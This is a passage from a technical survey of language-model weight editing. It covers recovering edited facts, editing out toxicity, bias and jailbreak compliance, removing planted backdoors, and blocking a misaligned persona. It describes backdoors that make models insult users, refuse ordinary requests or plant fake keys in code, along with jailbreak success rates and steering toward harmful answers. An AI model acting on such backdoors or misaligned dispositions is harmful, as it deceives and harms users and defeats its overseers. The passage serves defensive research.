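| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
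| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the edited models gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The last column is the stricter test, because a mask could put the old answer ahead just by making the new one less probable.

The mask contains no information about the subjects of the unseen edits, so the old answers must come from weights that survived both the edit and the mask. But training could have made the mask favour common answers, such as French for any question about someone's mother tongue. To check this, Holmov and colleagues applied the ROME masks to ten kinds of relation that were absent from training. The old answer returned in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL, almost as often as before, but in only 59% on Llama 3.2. Part of the success on Llama therefore probably depended on the kind of question.

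The masks also affected the models' general language ability. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. On Llama 3.2, MEMIT raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5.

### How an edit can hide a fact

A model gives each possible answer a score, and the ratio of two answers' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose the old answer has a score of 4 and the new one a score of 1, so the old answer is about 20 times as probable. An edit that adds 8 to the new answer's score makes the new answer about 148 times as probable as the old one. The old answer still has a score of 4, and would become the more probable answer again if something cancelled more than 5 of the added 8.

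Holmov and colleagues propose that ROME and MEMIT work roughly like this, with help from attention. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME added 4.55 to the new answer's score, 35 times as much as it had added to the old answer's score before the edit. Later attention layers then amplified this signal. Because an attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, a head that attends more to the edited signal attends less to everything else. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. When the researchers applied the mask, the extra attention largely disappeared.

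This would help explain why edits often fail to update related facts. If the model still contains the old fact, it can use that fact to answer questions that don't trigger the oversized signal.

An earlier paper, *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), treated the extra attention as a side effect of editing. The researchers used ROME to edit false facts into GPT-J, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, then asked about other properties of the same subjects, such as the tower's colour. Before editing, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new object (such as New York) 80% of the time. After editing, this fell to 12%. Copying the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 90% on one test and 54% on another.

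To test whether edits need this mechanism, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across different kinds of relation. More than a third of the edits still worked, so their conclusion that the masked weights are necessary for editing is too strong. They also report no comparison with a random mask of the same size, which might hinder editing too.

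Wang and colleagues also added a penalty during editing that kept the most affected attention heads close to their original behaviour. In tests on models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, this repaired much of the damage to other facts and lowered editing success by only 0.19%. This complicates the explanation because it shows that an edit can succeed without most of the extra attention in those heads, although the penalty did not stop other heads from carrying the signal.

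It is also unclear what the mask removes. On GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most, and the average change at the deleted positions was about a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. The mask may therefore weaken the layer's overall influence, which would let the rest of the network produce the old answer. In that case the old fact would still have survived the edit, but the shared weights would be a property of the layer rather than of the edits.

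### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Changing the prompt can also revive an old fact, without access to the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but reverts to the old one when the prompt includes certain context. For example, after an editor changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, the tester writes "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by". Other prompts begin with a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, or with a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

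On Llama 3 8B, these prompts brought back the old answer at the following rates, even though each editor had scored 100% on efficacy for the same facts:

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated old answer | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

The largest model tested, Qwen2.5 14B, did no better. With a Wikipedia summary, AlphaEdit's edits reverted in 72.6% of cases.

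Xie and colleagues first tried their prompts on models edited with ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, and kept only the prompts that had brought back the old answer. The resulting rates therefore show that editing methods share this weakness, but they don't measure how often edits fail in general.

Every prompt names the old answer, so the model may be copying it from the text instead of recalling it. The researchers traced the reversion mainly to attention heads in the later layers. Switching off the most important heads in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, but the same drop could occur if these heads were copying words from the prompt. A control prompt that named a third answer, neither old nor new, would help distinguish copying from recall.

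The researchers' experiment on unlearning is less open to this objection. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget selected topits until it refused to answer questions about them. They then ran an automatic search for text strings, which need not contain the answer, that would make the model answer again. The search succeeded in 50 cases across 26 topics. Late attention heads were again involved, and removing the most relevant 10% of the directions in which those heads write reduced the probability of the forgotten answer from 54% to 29%.

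The copying problem would also affect a test for a hidden preference. A model with no preference for owls will probably mention them more often if the prompt contains a paragraph about owls. The tester would therefore need to give the same prompt to the base model and count only the difference in mentions.

### Reversing selected edits

The most direct way to undo an edit is to restore the original weights, but someone who downloads an edited model may not have them. Paul Youssef and colleagues showed that edits are concentrated in the largest components of a matrix's singular value decomposition, so deleting those components removes the edits, including any the owner wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) later described a way to reverse only chosen edits.

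Their method splits the edited matrix into its $r$ largest pieces and a remainder, $W_{\text{edit}}=\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}+W_{\text{rest}}$, with $r$ set to 256 or 512 depending on the model. It then multiplies every entry of $u_i$ and $v_i$ by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate. After rescaling the results to their original lengths, giving $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$, it rebuilds the matrix:

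$$W_{\text{rev}}=\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i\,\tilde u_i\tilde v_i^{\top}+W_{\text{rest}} .$$

The gates learn from a rough substitute for the original model, which is the edited model with all $r$ pieces deleted. Training makes the model's predictions for the chosen facts match the substitute's, and a penalty discourages changes at every token except the subject's last one.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 or 1,000 edits and reversed 50 of them together. They tested rephrased questions and compared only the next token. With AlphaEdit, the results varied greatly by model:

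| Model and benchmark | Edits made | Chosen facts match the original model, before reversal | After reversal | Other edits still intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100 | 33% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1,000 | 27% | 80% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B, zsRE | 100 | 35% | 97% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 100 | 6% | 98% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 100 | 26% | 50% | 57% |
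| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 1,000 | 21% | 55% | 44% |

AlphaEdit therefore leaves many old facts recoverable in some models. The weak results on Llama 3 8B leave open whether the facts remained, because the substitute that served as the gates' target matched the original model on only 51% of the chosen facts after 100 edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that edits spread over several layers, as AlphaEdit's are, become harder to separate. ROME changes a single layer, and reversing its edits on Llama 3 8B raised agreement with the original model from 28% to 76%.

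The researchers tried a simpler method, using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the substitute's answers, and it often did as well as the gates. On Llama 3 8B with 100 CounterFact edits, it restored 51% of the chosen facts and kept 79% of the other edits, compared with 50% and 57% for the gates. On zsRE, the gates were generally better at preserving the other edits.

Reversing an edit can leave part of it in the model, and reversal was less complete for the exact wording used to make the edit. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, agreement with the original model rose to 96% on the rephrased CounterFact questions but only to 59% on the prompts used to make the edits.

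### What reversibility means for safety

If an attacker has planted false facts in a model, reversing the edits may let the owner restore the old answers without retraining the model or having a clean copy. However, the owner has to know which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues assume that a separate detector has already found them, and they did not test how the detector's mistakes would affect the result.

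The same techniques weaken any claim that editing has erased something harmful. If a developer edits a model to suppress dangerous knowledge and releases the weights, someone else may be able to recover that knowledge. Holmov and colleagues suggest that their mask could also protect a released model from hostile edits. But anyone who can edit the weights can also replace the deleted ones or try a different layer, so the mask would probably deter only people who use standard tools unchanged.

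A good score on the requested benchmark does not show that an edit is free of other behaviours, because a sparse edit can make the requested improvement and also introduce a behaviour nobody requested, as Mendoza-Smith's did.

The three studies cover a limited range of methods and models, and all of them examined facts rather than inherited traits. The mask study did not test AlphaEdit, editors such as MEND that train a separate network to predict weight changes, or models above 7 billion parameters. The reversal study used models of up to 8 billion parameters and the prompt study up to 14 billion, far below the size of the leading models.

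None of them tested projection edits either. ROME adds a matrix to $W$, so anyone who can work out that matrix can subtract it. A projection along $u$ deletes the row $u^{\top}W$, which nobody can calculate from the edited matrix alone, so in this narrow sense it does remove something. But the deleted part, $u\,(u^{\top}W)$, has rank one, so a rank-1 adapter on the edited matrix could restore it exactly if training found the right values. Other layers that still use the trait's direction might make those values easier to find. A fair test of a projection edit should therefore include a short round of further training as well as new prompts.

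## Trials of editing out toxicity, social bias and backdoors

Editing has greatly reduced unwanted behaviours in several models when researchers knew beforehand which behaviour to target. These behaviours include toxic language, social stereotypes, compliance with harmful requests and planted backdoors. They resemble hidden traits more than facts do, because each can appear in reply to many different prompts. Side effects varied, and fine-tuning sometimes worked as well as editing or better.

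### Toxic language as a set of facts

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, tried to correct toxicity with the fact editor MEMIT. They collected 1,298 harmless-looking prompts that tended to make GPT-2 XL write toxic text. MEMIT needs a subject and an object, and a toxic continuation has neither. For the subject, they used the phrase in each prompt that a toxicity classifier scored highest, and for the object, they used the first token of the toxic continuation.

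Causal tracing with these phrases pointed to the first six feed-forward layers. The researchers then used MEMIT to make the model give a stock refusal instead, editing either the traced layers or layers picked at random:

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
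| Several random layers from the whole network | 28.6% | 106.1 |

Editing random layers from the whole network worked much better than editing the traced ones, at almost the same perplexity. This matches what Peter Hase and colleagues found for facts. But the random edits also produced more broken text, which a classifier may not mark as toxic, so part of the apparent improvement may be damage to the model. An automatic judge also rated the text produced after editing the traced layers as more coherent.

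A second version of the edit, which lowers the probability of the toxic token without specifying a replacement, worked better. When applied to the traced layers and tested on a sample of 100 prompts, it left 22.3% of continuations toxic, compared with 31.3% for the first version, and the text was more coherent. Das and colleagues call this deletion, but making one token less likely does not show that the toxic association has been removed from the weights.

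Even these figures may be too favourable, because the researchers tested the edits only on the prompts used to make them. Some toxicity probably remains because each edit targets only the start of the reply, so the model can still turn toxic later in the sentence. Edits that targeted whole replies often produced nonsense. The study doesn't compare the edits with fine-tuning.

### Projecting out a toxic subspace

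ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), the editing method of Uppaal and colleagues, looks for directions that toxic texts have in common instead of correcting prompts one at a time. The editor starts with pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. At each layer, the editor records the model's internal vector for both texts, $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$, and takes the difference. Part of that difference reflects very common words and punctuation, which the model needs for any text. This part lies along the average vector $\mu$ of the non-toxic texts, so the editor removes it:

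$$t_i=\Big(I-\frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\Big)(x_i^{+}-x_i^{-}).$$

The editor stacks the vectors $t_i$ as the rows of a matrix $T$ and computes its singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the differences. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the logit lens mapped the first two directions to swear words and insults, and the next two to topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues kept two directions for this model and ten for larger ones. They applied a projection edit to the down-projections from a middle layer onwards (layer 11 in GPT-2 medium), because editing earlier layers did more damage.

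With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that trains a model to favour the better text in each pair, reduced the score only to 36.4% with 2,000 pairs. DPO did less harm to the model's fluency, however, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 29.9, while ProFS raised it to 32.5. On four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, ProFS changed the average score on seven ability tests by less than 0.7 percentage points.

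Removing the common-word component was essential. When the researchers skipped that step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so the toxicity score alone would have made the broken model look better.

ProFS also worked almost as well when the researchers swapped the labels on half of the pairs. The directions depend only on

$$T^{\top}T=\sum_i t_i t_i^{\top},$$

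and changing $t_i$ to $-t_i$ leaves each term the same. (Swapped labels do slightly change $\mu$.) A projection removes both ends of a direction, so the editor doesn't need to know which text in a pair is the toxic one. The pairs still have to differ mainly in toxicity.

Since the two directions in GPT-2 correspond to swear words, the edit may remove rude vocabulary more than hostility. A second experiment edited Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 500 examples of a broader preference for harmless answers. An AI judge preferred the edited model's answers to the original's in 78.2% of cases, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Uppaal and colleagues had to remove more directions for this than for toxicity, which suggests that a more complex disposition spans more directions.

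### Social stereotypes

A model has a measurable stereotype if it consistently assigns a higher probability to one completion of a sentence than to its opposite. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotyped word and "determined" as the opposite. An unbiased model should assign the stereotyped version the higher probability in 50% of such sentences. A third word, "fish", makes the sentence meaningless and tests whether the model can still distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

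BiasEdit trains small auxiliary networks to compute changes to the down-projections. Training rewards changes that make the two meaningful versions equally likely and penalises changes to the model's predictions for the meaningless one. Xu and colleagues edited one to three blocks near the end of each model, choosing whichever gave the best result. Edits to the first blocks did more harm to language ability. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the model preferred the stereotype, before and after editing:

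| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Largest fall in sense-or-nonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | 8.8 points |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | 5.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | 8.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | 13.4 points |

The reductions are large, but Xu and colleagues understate the side effects when they describe them as "little to no impact". After the gender edits, Llama 3 preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one in about 82% of comparisons, down from 96%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The other models lost at most 1.4 points on general tests.

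The researchers compared BiasEdit with fine-tuning on only one model, GPT-2 medium. The fine-tuning used extra training sentences with the gender, race or religion words swapped. It hardly reduced the bias (from 65.6% to 63.3% for gender), though it also did less damage than BiasEdit. Another baseline used probes to find directions associated with a bias and projected them out of the model's internal representations. On Llama 3, it lowered the gender score only to 68.2% and slightly raised the race score. Removing a direction found by a probe can therefore work poorly, even for a well-studied bias.

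BiasEdit's scores also come from many separately edited models. The auxiliary networks computed an edit from each batch of test sentences, and the researchers scored the edited model on that same batch. This is closer to the efficacy test for a fact edit than to a test of generalisation.

For a harder test, Xu and colleagues replaced the completions with synonyms. Editing moved eight of the twelve scores closer to 50%. For Mistral, however, it moved gender from 48.2% to 58.2% and religion from 53.5% to 58.2%, introducing a bias that the test had not found before. The three scores for the edited Llama model are within 0.01 points of its scores on the original words, a strange coincidence that may be an error. The unedited Llama model preferred the stereotype in 72.3% of the original gender sentences but in only 45.4% of those with synonyms. The benchmark therefore seems to measure reactions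 to particular words as much as a general attitude, and none of these tests examined text the models wrote.

Other work on social bias shows that it is hard to define what an edit should leave unchanged. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) contrasts the prompts "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because". Editing should remove the model's assumption about the salesperson's gender but keep the one about the king's. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025), which tests BiasEdit among other methods, warns in its subtitle that reducing one bias can worsen others.

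Editing single neurons carries risks too. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes neurons that respond to gendered words from "general neurons" that many computations depend on, and reports that editing just two general neurons can destroy all of a model's abilities. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small feed-forward network to one layer.

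### Harmful requests

*EVA* defends against jailbreaks with a fact edit whose subject is a harmful request. To build the keys, Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o pick out the word that expresses the harmful intent in each request. They then use gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", while penalising changes to its predictions on harmless requests. Finally, they use MEMIT's update to write these key-value pairs into the down-projections of several layers, taking the choice of layers from earlier work on facts.

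They tested five chat models with three kinds of jailbreak on four sets of harmful requests. They then repeated the tests with attacks designed specifically against the edited models. MT-Bench, the measure of general ability in this table, scores conversational answers out of 10:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before | After | After, with new attacks | MT-Bench, before | After *EVA* | After LoRA safety training |
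|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 | 6.84 | 5.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89 | 6.31 | 6.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 | 7.35 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 | 7.44 | 8.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 | 8.48 | 8.39 |

The protection held up well against the new attacks, although on Qwen2.5 they succeeded about nine times as often as the old ones. General ability fell in four of the five models. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters preserved general ability better in three models. But on Vicuna, the model for which Wang and colleagues compared the averages, LoRA gave weaker protection than the edit, and 23.2% of attacks still succeeded. LoRA training took 1.5 hours there, compared with 0.4 hours for the edit.

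Editing for one category of harm, such as cybercrime, also reduced compliance with harmful requests in categories the researchers had not edited. They found that the keys for different kinds of harmful request lie close together, so a change to one affects the others. This kind of overlap causes damage in fact editing but is useful here.

The edit works best when it has only one response to produce. One kind of attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded 54.5% of the time before editing. That rate fell to 0.8% when the edit aimed for the same refusal to every request, but only to 21.3% when it aimed for refusals that explained what was wrong with each request. Wang and colleagues suggest that a change to a few layers has too little capacity for many different answers. That would be a problem for anyone trying to replace a trait with sensible behaviour in each situation.

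Editing even one token too many can sharply reduce a model's general ability. The researchers also edited models that accept images, using the keys of image tokens (the vectors that represent parts of a picture). On one of these models, editing a single image token per example reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 3% and left the general ability score almost unchanged, at 69.3 compared with 69.1 before. Editing two tokens lowered the score to 45.4, and editing three lowered it to 19.7.

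Words such as "hack" and "bomb" also appear in harmless questions about security or history, so an edit keyed to such a word might make the model refuse those questions too. The main ability tests are unlikely to reveal this because they cover conversation, reasoning, summarising and similar tasks. XSTest, the benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, would be a better check.

### Backdoors, and why removing one can weaken refusal

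Of these targets, a backdoor is the closest to a hidden trait, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) present NEEDLE, a projection edit for backdoors, in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. They planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a fake password-like key into code, and each behaviour had two versions with different triggers.

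To find a backdoor's direction, the editor runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averages the residual stream over the model's replies in each case. It then takes the difference between the two averages, removes the component along the average without the trigger, and scales the result to a unit vector $b$. The plain projection edit along $b$ reduced the success rate of Gemma's insult backdoor from 100% to 5.5%. But in a safety test, the edit also increased the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

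The cause was an overlap between $b$ and the directions that help the model refuse. Kim and colleagues found four such directions by comparing replies that refused harmful requests with replies that complied. Removing all four from Gemma's activations lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 18%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at 56% or more. In Qwen, the insult backdoor's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the closest direction in this refusal subspace. A plain projection along $b$ reduces the component along that direction by $0.59^2$, or about 35%.

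NEEDLE removes the backdoor without changing what each edited matrix writes in the refusal subspace. Let the columns of $R$ be the four refusal directions, perpendicular and of length one. The part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace is $u=(I-RR^{\top})b$, and the edit is

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Since $b\cdot u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, multiplying by $b^{\top}$ gives $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the matrix no longer writes along the backdoor direction. The matrix's contribution to refusal stays the same because $R^{\top}u=0$ and therefore $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$.

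Suppose the refusal direction is $(0,1)$ and the backdoor direction is $b=(0.8,0.6)$. A plain projection turns an output of $(0,1)$ into $(-0.48,0.64)$ and loses 36% of the refusal signal. With NEEDLE, $u=(0.8,0)$ and the output becomes $(-0.75,1)$. This has no component along $b$ and keeps the whole refusal signal, but the overall change is larger and the first coordinate moves further from zero. The closer the two directions are, the larger this extra change has to be. If $b$ lay inside the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

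Kim and colleagues applied the edit to both the attention and the feed-forward output matrices in layers 12 to 34. Changing one layer alters the inputs to later ones, which can disturb refusal again. They therefore edited the layers in order and added a small correction to each down-projection to restore the refusal signal. On Gemma's insult backdoor, harmful answers rose by 14.0 points with a plain projection, 11.6 when they protected only the main refusal direction, and 5.8 with the full method.

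The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A negative loss of ability means that the model improved, and the last two columns give the change in the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully:

| Method | Backdoor works, Gemma | Backdoor works, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma | Ability lost, Qwen | Harmful answers, Gemma | Harmful answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
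| No defence | 99.5% | 99.1% | | | | |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | +4.0 | −3.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% | +1.4 | −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| CROW (fine-tuning) | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX (fine-tuning) | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% | +6.5 | +1.4 |

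NEEDLE has the lowest backdoor success rate on both models, but most of the comparison is uneven because NEEDLE requires the trigger and only one of the fine-tuning methods had the same information. That method trains on triggered prompts paired with normal answers, and it reduced the success rates of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less. NEEDLE left rates of up to 15.5% on the refusal backdoors.

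That method's high average comes entirely from the code backdoors, which still worked at least 84% of the time. The method's 100 training examples came from a general set of instructions, whereas Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to compute NEEDLE's direction for these backdoors. Since the code backdoors respond only to coding requests, fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts might have worked much better.

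On the refusal backdoors, fine-tuning the model to answer triggered prompts raised the share of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE. These backdoors are difficult for both methods because the behaviour to remove is itself a refusal. To separate the trigger's effect from refusal in general, Kim and colleagues placed the same ordinary reply after triggered and untriggered prompts and measured how the activations differed.

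NEEDLE also reduced an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and to 5% or less in two models whose backdoors came from full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. Changing all the weights can therefore still produce a behaviour that depends largely on one direction in each layer.

This approach requires knowing the trigger, since computing $b$ takes prompts that contain it. Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as the second stage of a defence, after another method has recovered the trigger. They also leave open whether further training could bring a backdoor back, so the results don't yet show whether NEEDLE removes backdoors or only suppresses them.

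### What the editors needed to know

Every successful edit targeted a named behaviour and used examples that isolated it. Researchers compared toxic text with non-toxic text, stereotyped completions with opposite ones, or prompts containing the backdoor trigger with prompts lacking it. *EVA* used harmful requests with a chosen refusal, and harmless requests to limit side effects. ProFS noticeably reduced toxicity with only 50 pairs, and NEEDLE used only 100 examples for the backdoor direction.

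A direct test of the behaviour was just as important, because researchers used it to design the edit as well as to judge the result. Xu and colleagues needed their stereotype score to choose which blocks to edit. Kim and colleagues computed the backdoor direction by averaging over the whole reply, and also tried computing it at the last token of the prompt. On Gemma, a plain projection left the backdoor working 5.5% of the time with the first direction and 100% of the time with the second. The two directions looked equally valid, and the researchers could tell them apart only by supplying the trigger and checking the answer.

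For a hidden trait, a method such as STIFLE would first have to identify the trait before an editor could write the examples and the test. ProFS's tolerance of swapped labels suggests that an editor could instead pair a suspect student's replies with its base model's replies to the same prompts, without knowing what the trait was. But the replies would differ in everything the student had learned, so the strongest directions might correspond to a useful skill instead of the trait.

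## Editing out a misaligned disposition, compared with preventing it in training

Unlike NEEDLE's backdoors, emergent misalignment has no trigger that an editor can use to find its direction. Nadaf tried both to remove it from finished weights and to prevent it during training, using directions found in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. All three weight edits failed. Blocking the directions during training prevented the misalignment, but also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

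### A persona found before any harmful training

Nadaf started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in the residual stream came from the description of the writer.

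Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. In each subject, the main directions of difference formed a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008. About 82% of the shared part lay outside the directions that distinguish writing styles, such as formal and casual.

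These directions could change the model's behaviour without any fine-tuning. When Nadaf added the leading direction to the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30, the share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition and reached 45.4% at the greatest strength that left the text coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. Blank and colleagues had similarly found that, for inherited preferences, the base model already contained the direction that made it favour an animal.

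### Blocking the persona during and after training

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while blocking the persona at those three layers. If the columns of $Q$ span the subspace at one layer, blocking replaces each token's vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h .$$

This is the projection edit applied to activations instead of weights. The gradients pass through the same projection, so earlier layers get no training signal to write along the blocked directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect the model's learned weights. A larger Qwen model graded the answers.

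| What Nadaf blocked, and when | Misaligned answers, no blocking | Persona blocked | Random subspace blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Activations, after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Weight updates, throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |

The first result covers 2,100 answers from three training runs, and it held up in several variations. The rate stayed at 0.0% when the training data encouraged reckless behaviour in extreme sports, and it was 0.02% after a second pass through the financial data. The persona directions overlap with one that represents the model's usual role as an assistant, but blocking only the part outside that assistant direction also gave 0.0%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on disrupting that role.

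Blocking the same directions after training removed only about 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Nadaf suggests this could be because the trained model also expresses its misalignment through other directions, or because blocking is weaker when it begins after training.

Prevention also removed the narrow behaviour, which makes the result hard to interpret. Without blocking, the fine-tuned model gave reckless advice on 90% of financial questions, and with blocking it gave none. Losing this behaviour is desirable, but the model may have learned nothing from the data, since such a model would also score 0.0% on both tests. Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment ratings as the broad misalignment, so anything that improved all the answers would appear to erase the narrow behaviour. Nadaf did not test the protected model's general abilities, or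 whether it could still write a convincing villain. The random control matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much the model uses it, so it does not rule out that blocking any heavily used subspace might have a large effect.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to weight editing. Nadaf removed the persona component from every update to the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the model became just as misaligned. This can happen if, for example, fine-tuning teaches an early layer to write a signal $a$ that is perpendicular to the persona direction $u$, and an unchanged later layer responds to $a$ by writing along $u$. The weight update then has no component along $u$ to remove, but the persona still appears in the activations, where a projection can block it.

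### Three edits to finished weights

All three were projection edits to attention output matrices and down-projections, using directions that Nadaf had found in activations. Nadaf measured the results by the log-probability of a prewritten misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, rather than by the model's own answers. A successful edit should lower this margin.

The first edit tested whether a standing disposition to be harmful can be separated from the ability to portray a harmful character. Nadaf extracted a direction for each, removed the portrayal direction from the disposition direction, and projected what remained out of six matrices in layers 18, 24 and 30. The edit did not selectively reduce misalignment, although the two directions seemed geometrically separate, with about 99% of the disposition direction left after the subtraction. The edit lowered the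 margin for misaligned answers by 0.23 and the margin for in-character writing, such as a villain's dialogue, by 0.46, and the difference between the two reductions was within the noise.

Nadaf applied the second edit to three published models that other researchers had made misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The edit took each adapter's weight change $\Delta W$ and subtracted its persona component, $UU^{\top}\Delta W$, where the columns of $U$ span the persona directions. That component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. A random subspace of the same size, 12 dimensions out of 5,120, would be expected to contain about 0.2% of the change, measured by squared size. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 in each model, and the edit lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15. In two of the three models, the narrow behaviour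 fell more than the broad misalignment did.

For the third edit, Nadaf returned to the original model and projected all 12 directions out of the same six matrices as in the first edit. This removed less than 1% of those matrices by size. Nadaf then tested whether the edit had made the model resistant to the persona.

### The dose test

The test injects the persona direction into the residual stream in increasing amounts and records the dose at which misalignment appears. At each of the three layers it adds

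$$\alpha\, s\,\hat u,$$

where $\hat u$ is the persona direction, $s$ the typical length of the residual-stream vector at that layer, and $\alpha$ the dose. If an edit has removed something the behaviour depends on, the model should need a larger dose, or its margin should rise more slowly as the dose increases. If the edit has only suppressed the behaviour, the old dose should bring it back. Nadaf counted the behaviour as having returned once the margin was 4 above its level at zero dose.

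| Model and injected direction | Dose at which the behaviour returned | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, persona direction | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited model, same direction | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited model, direction extracted again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited model, random direction | Never | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose and responded slightly more strongly. Nadaf extracted the direction again to check whether the persona had moved somewhere the first injection would miss. About 97% of the new direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared, so the persona had not moved. The edit changed only three of the 48 layers, and the other 45 could still write along the same directions. No weights had been restored, although Nadaf describes the persona as having re-formed in that subspace.

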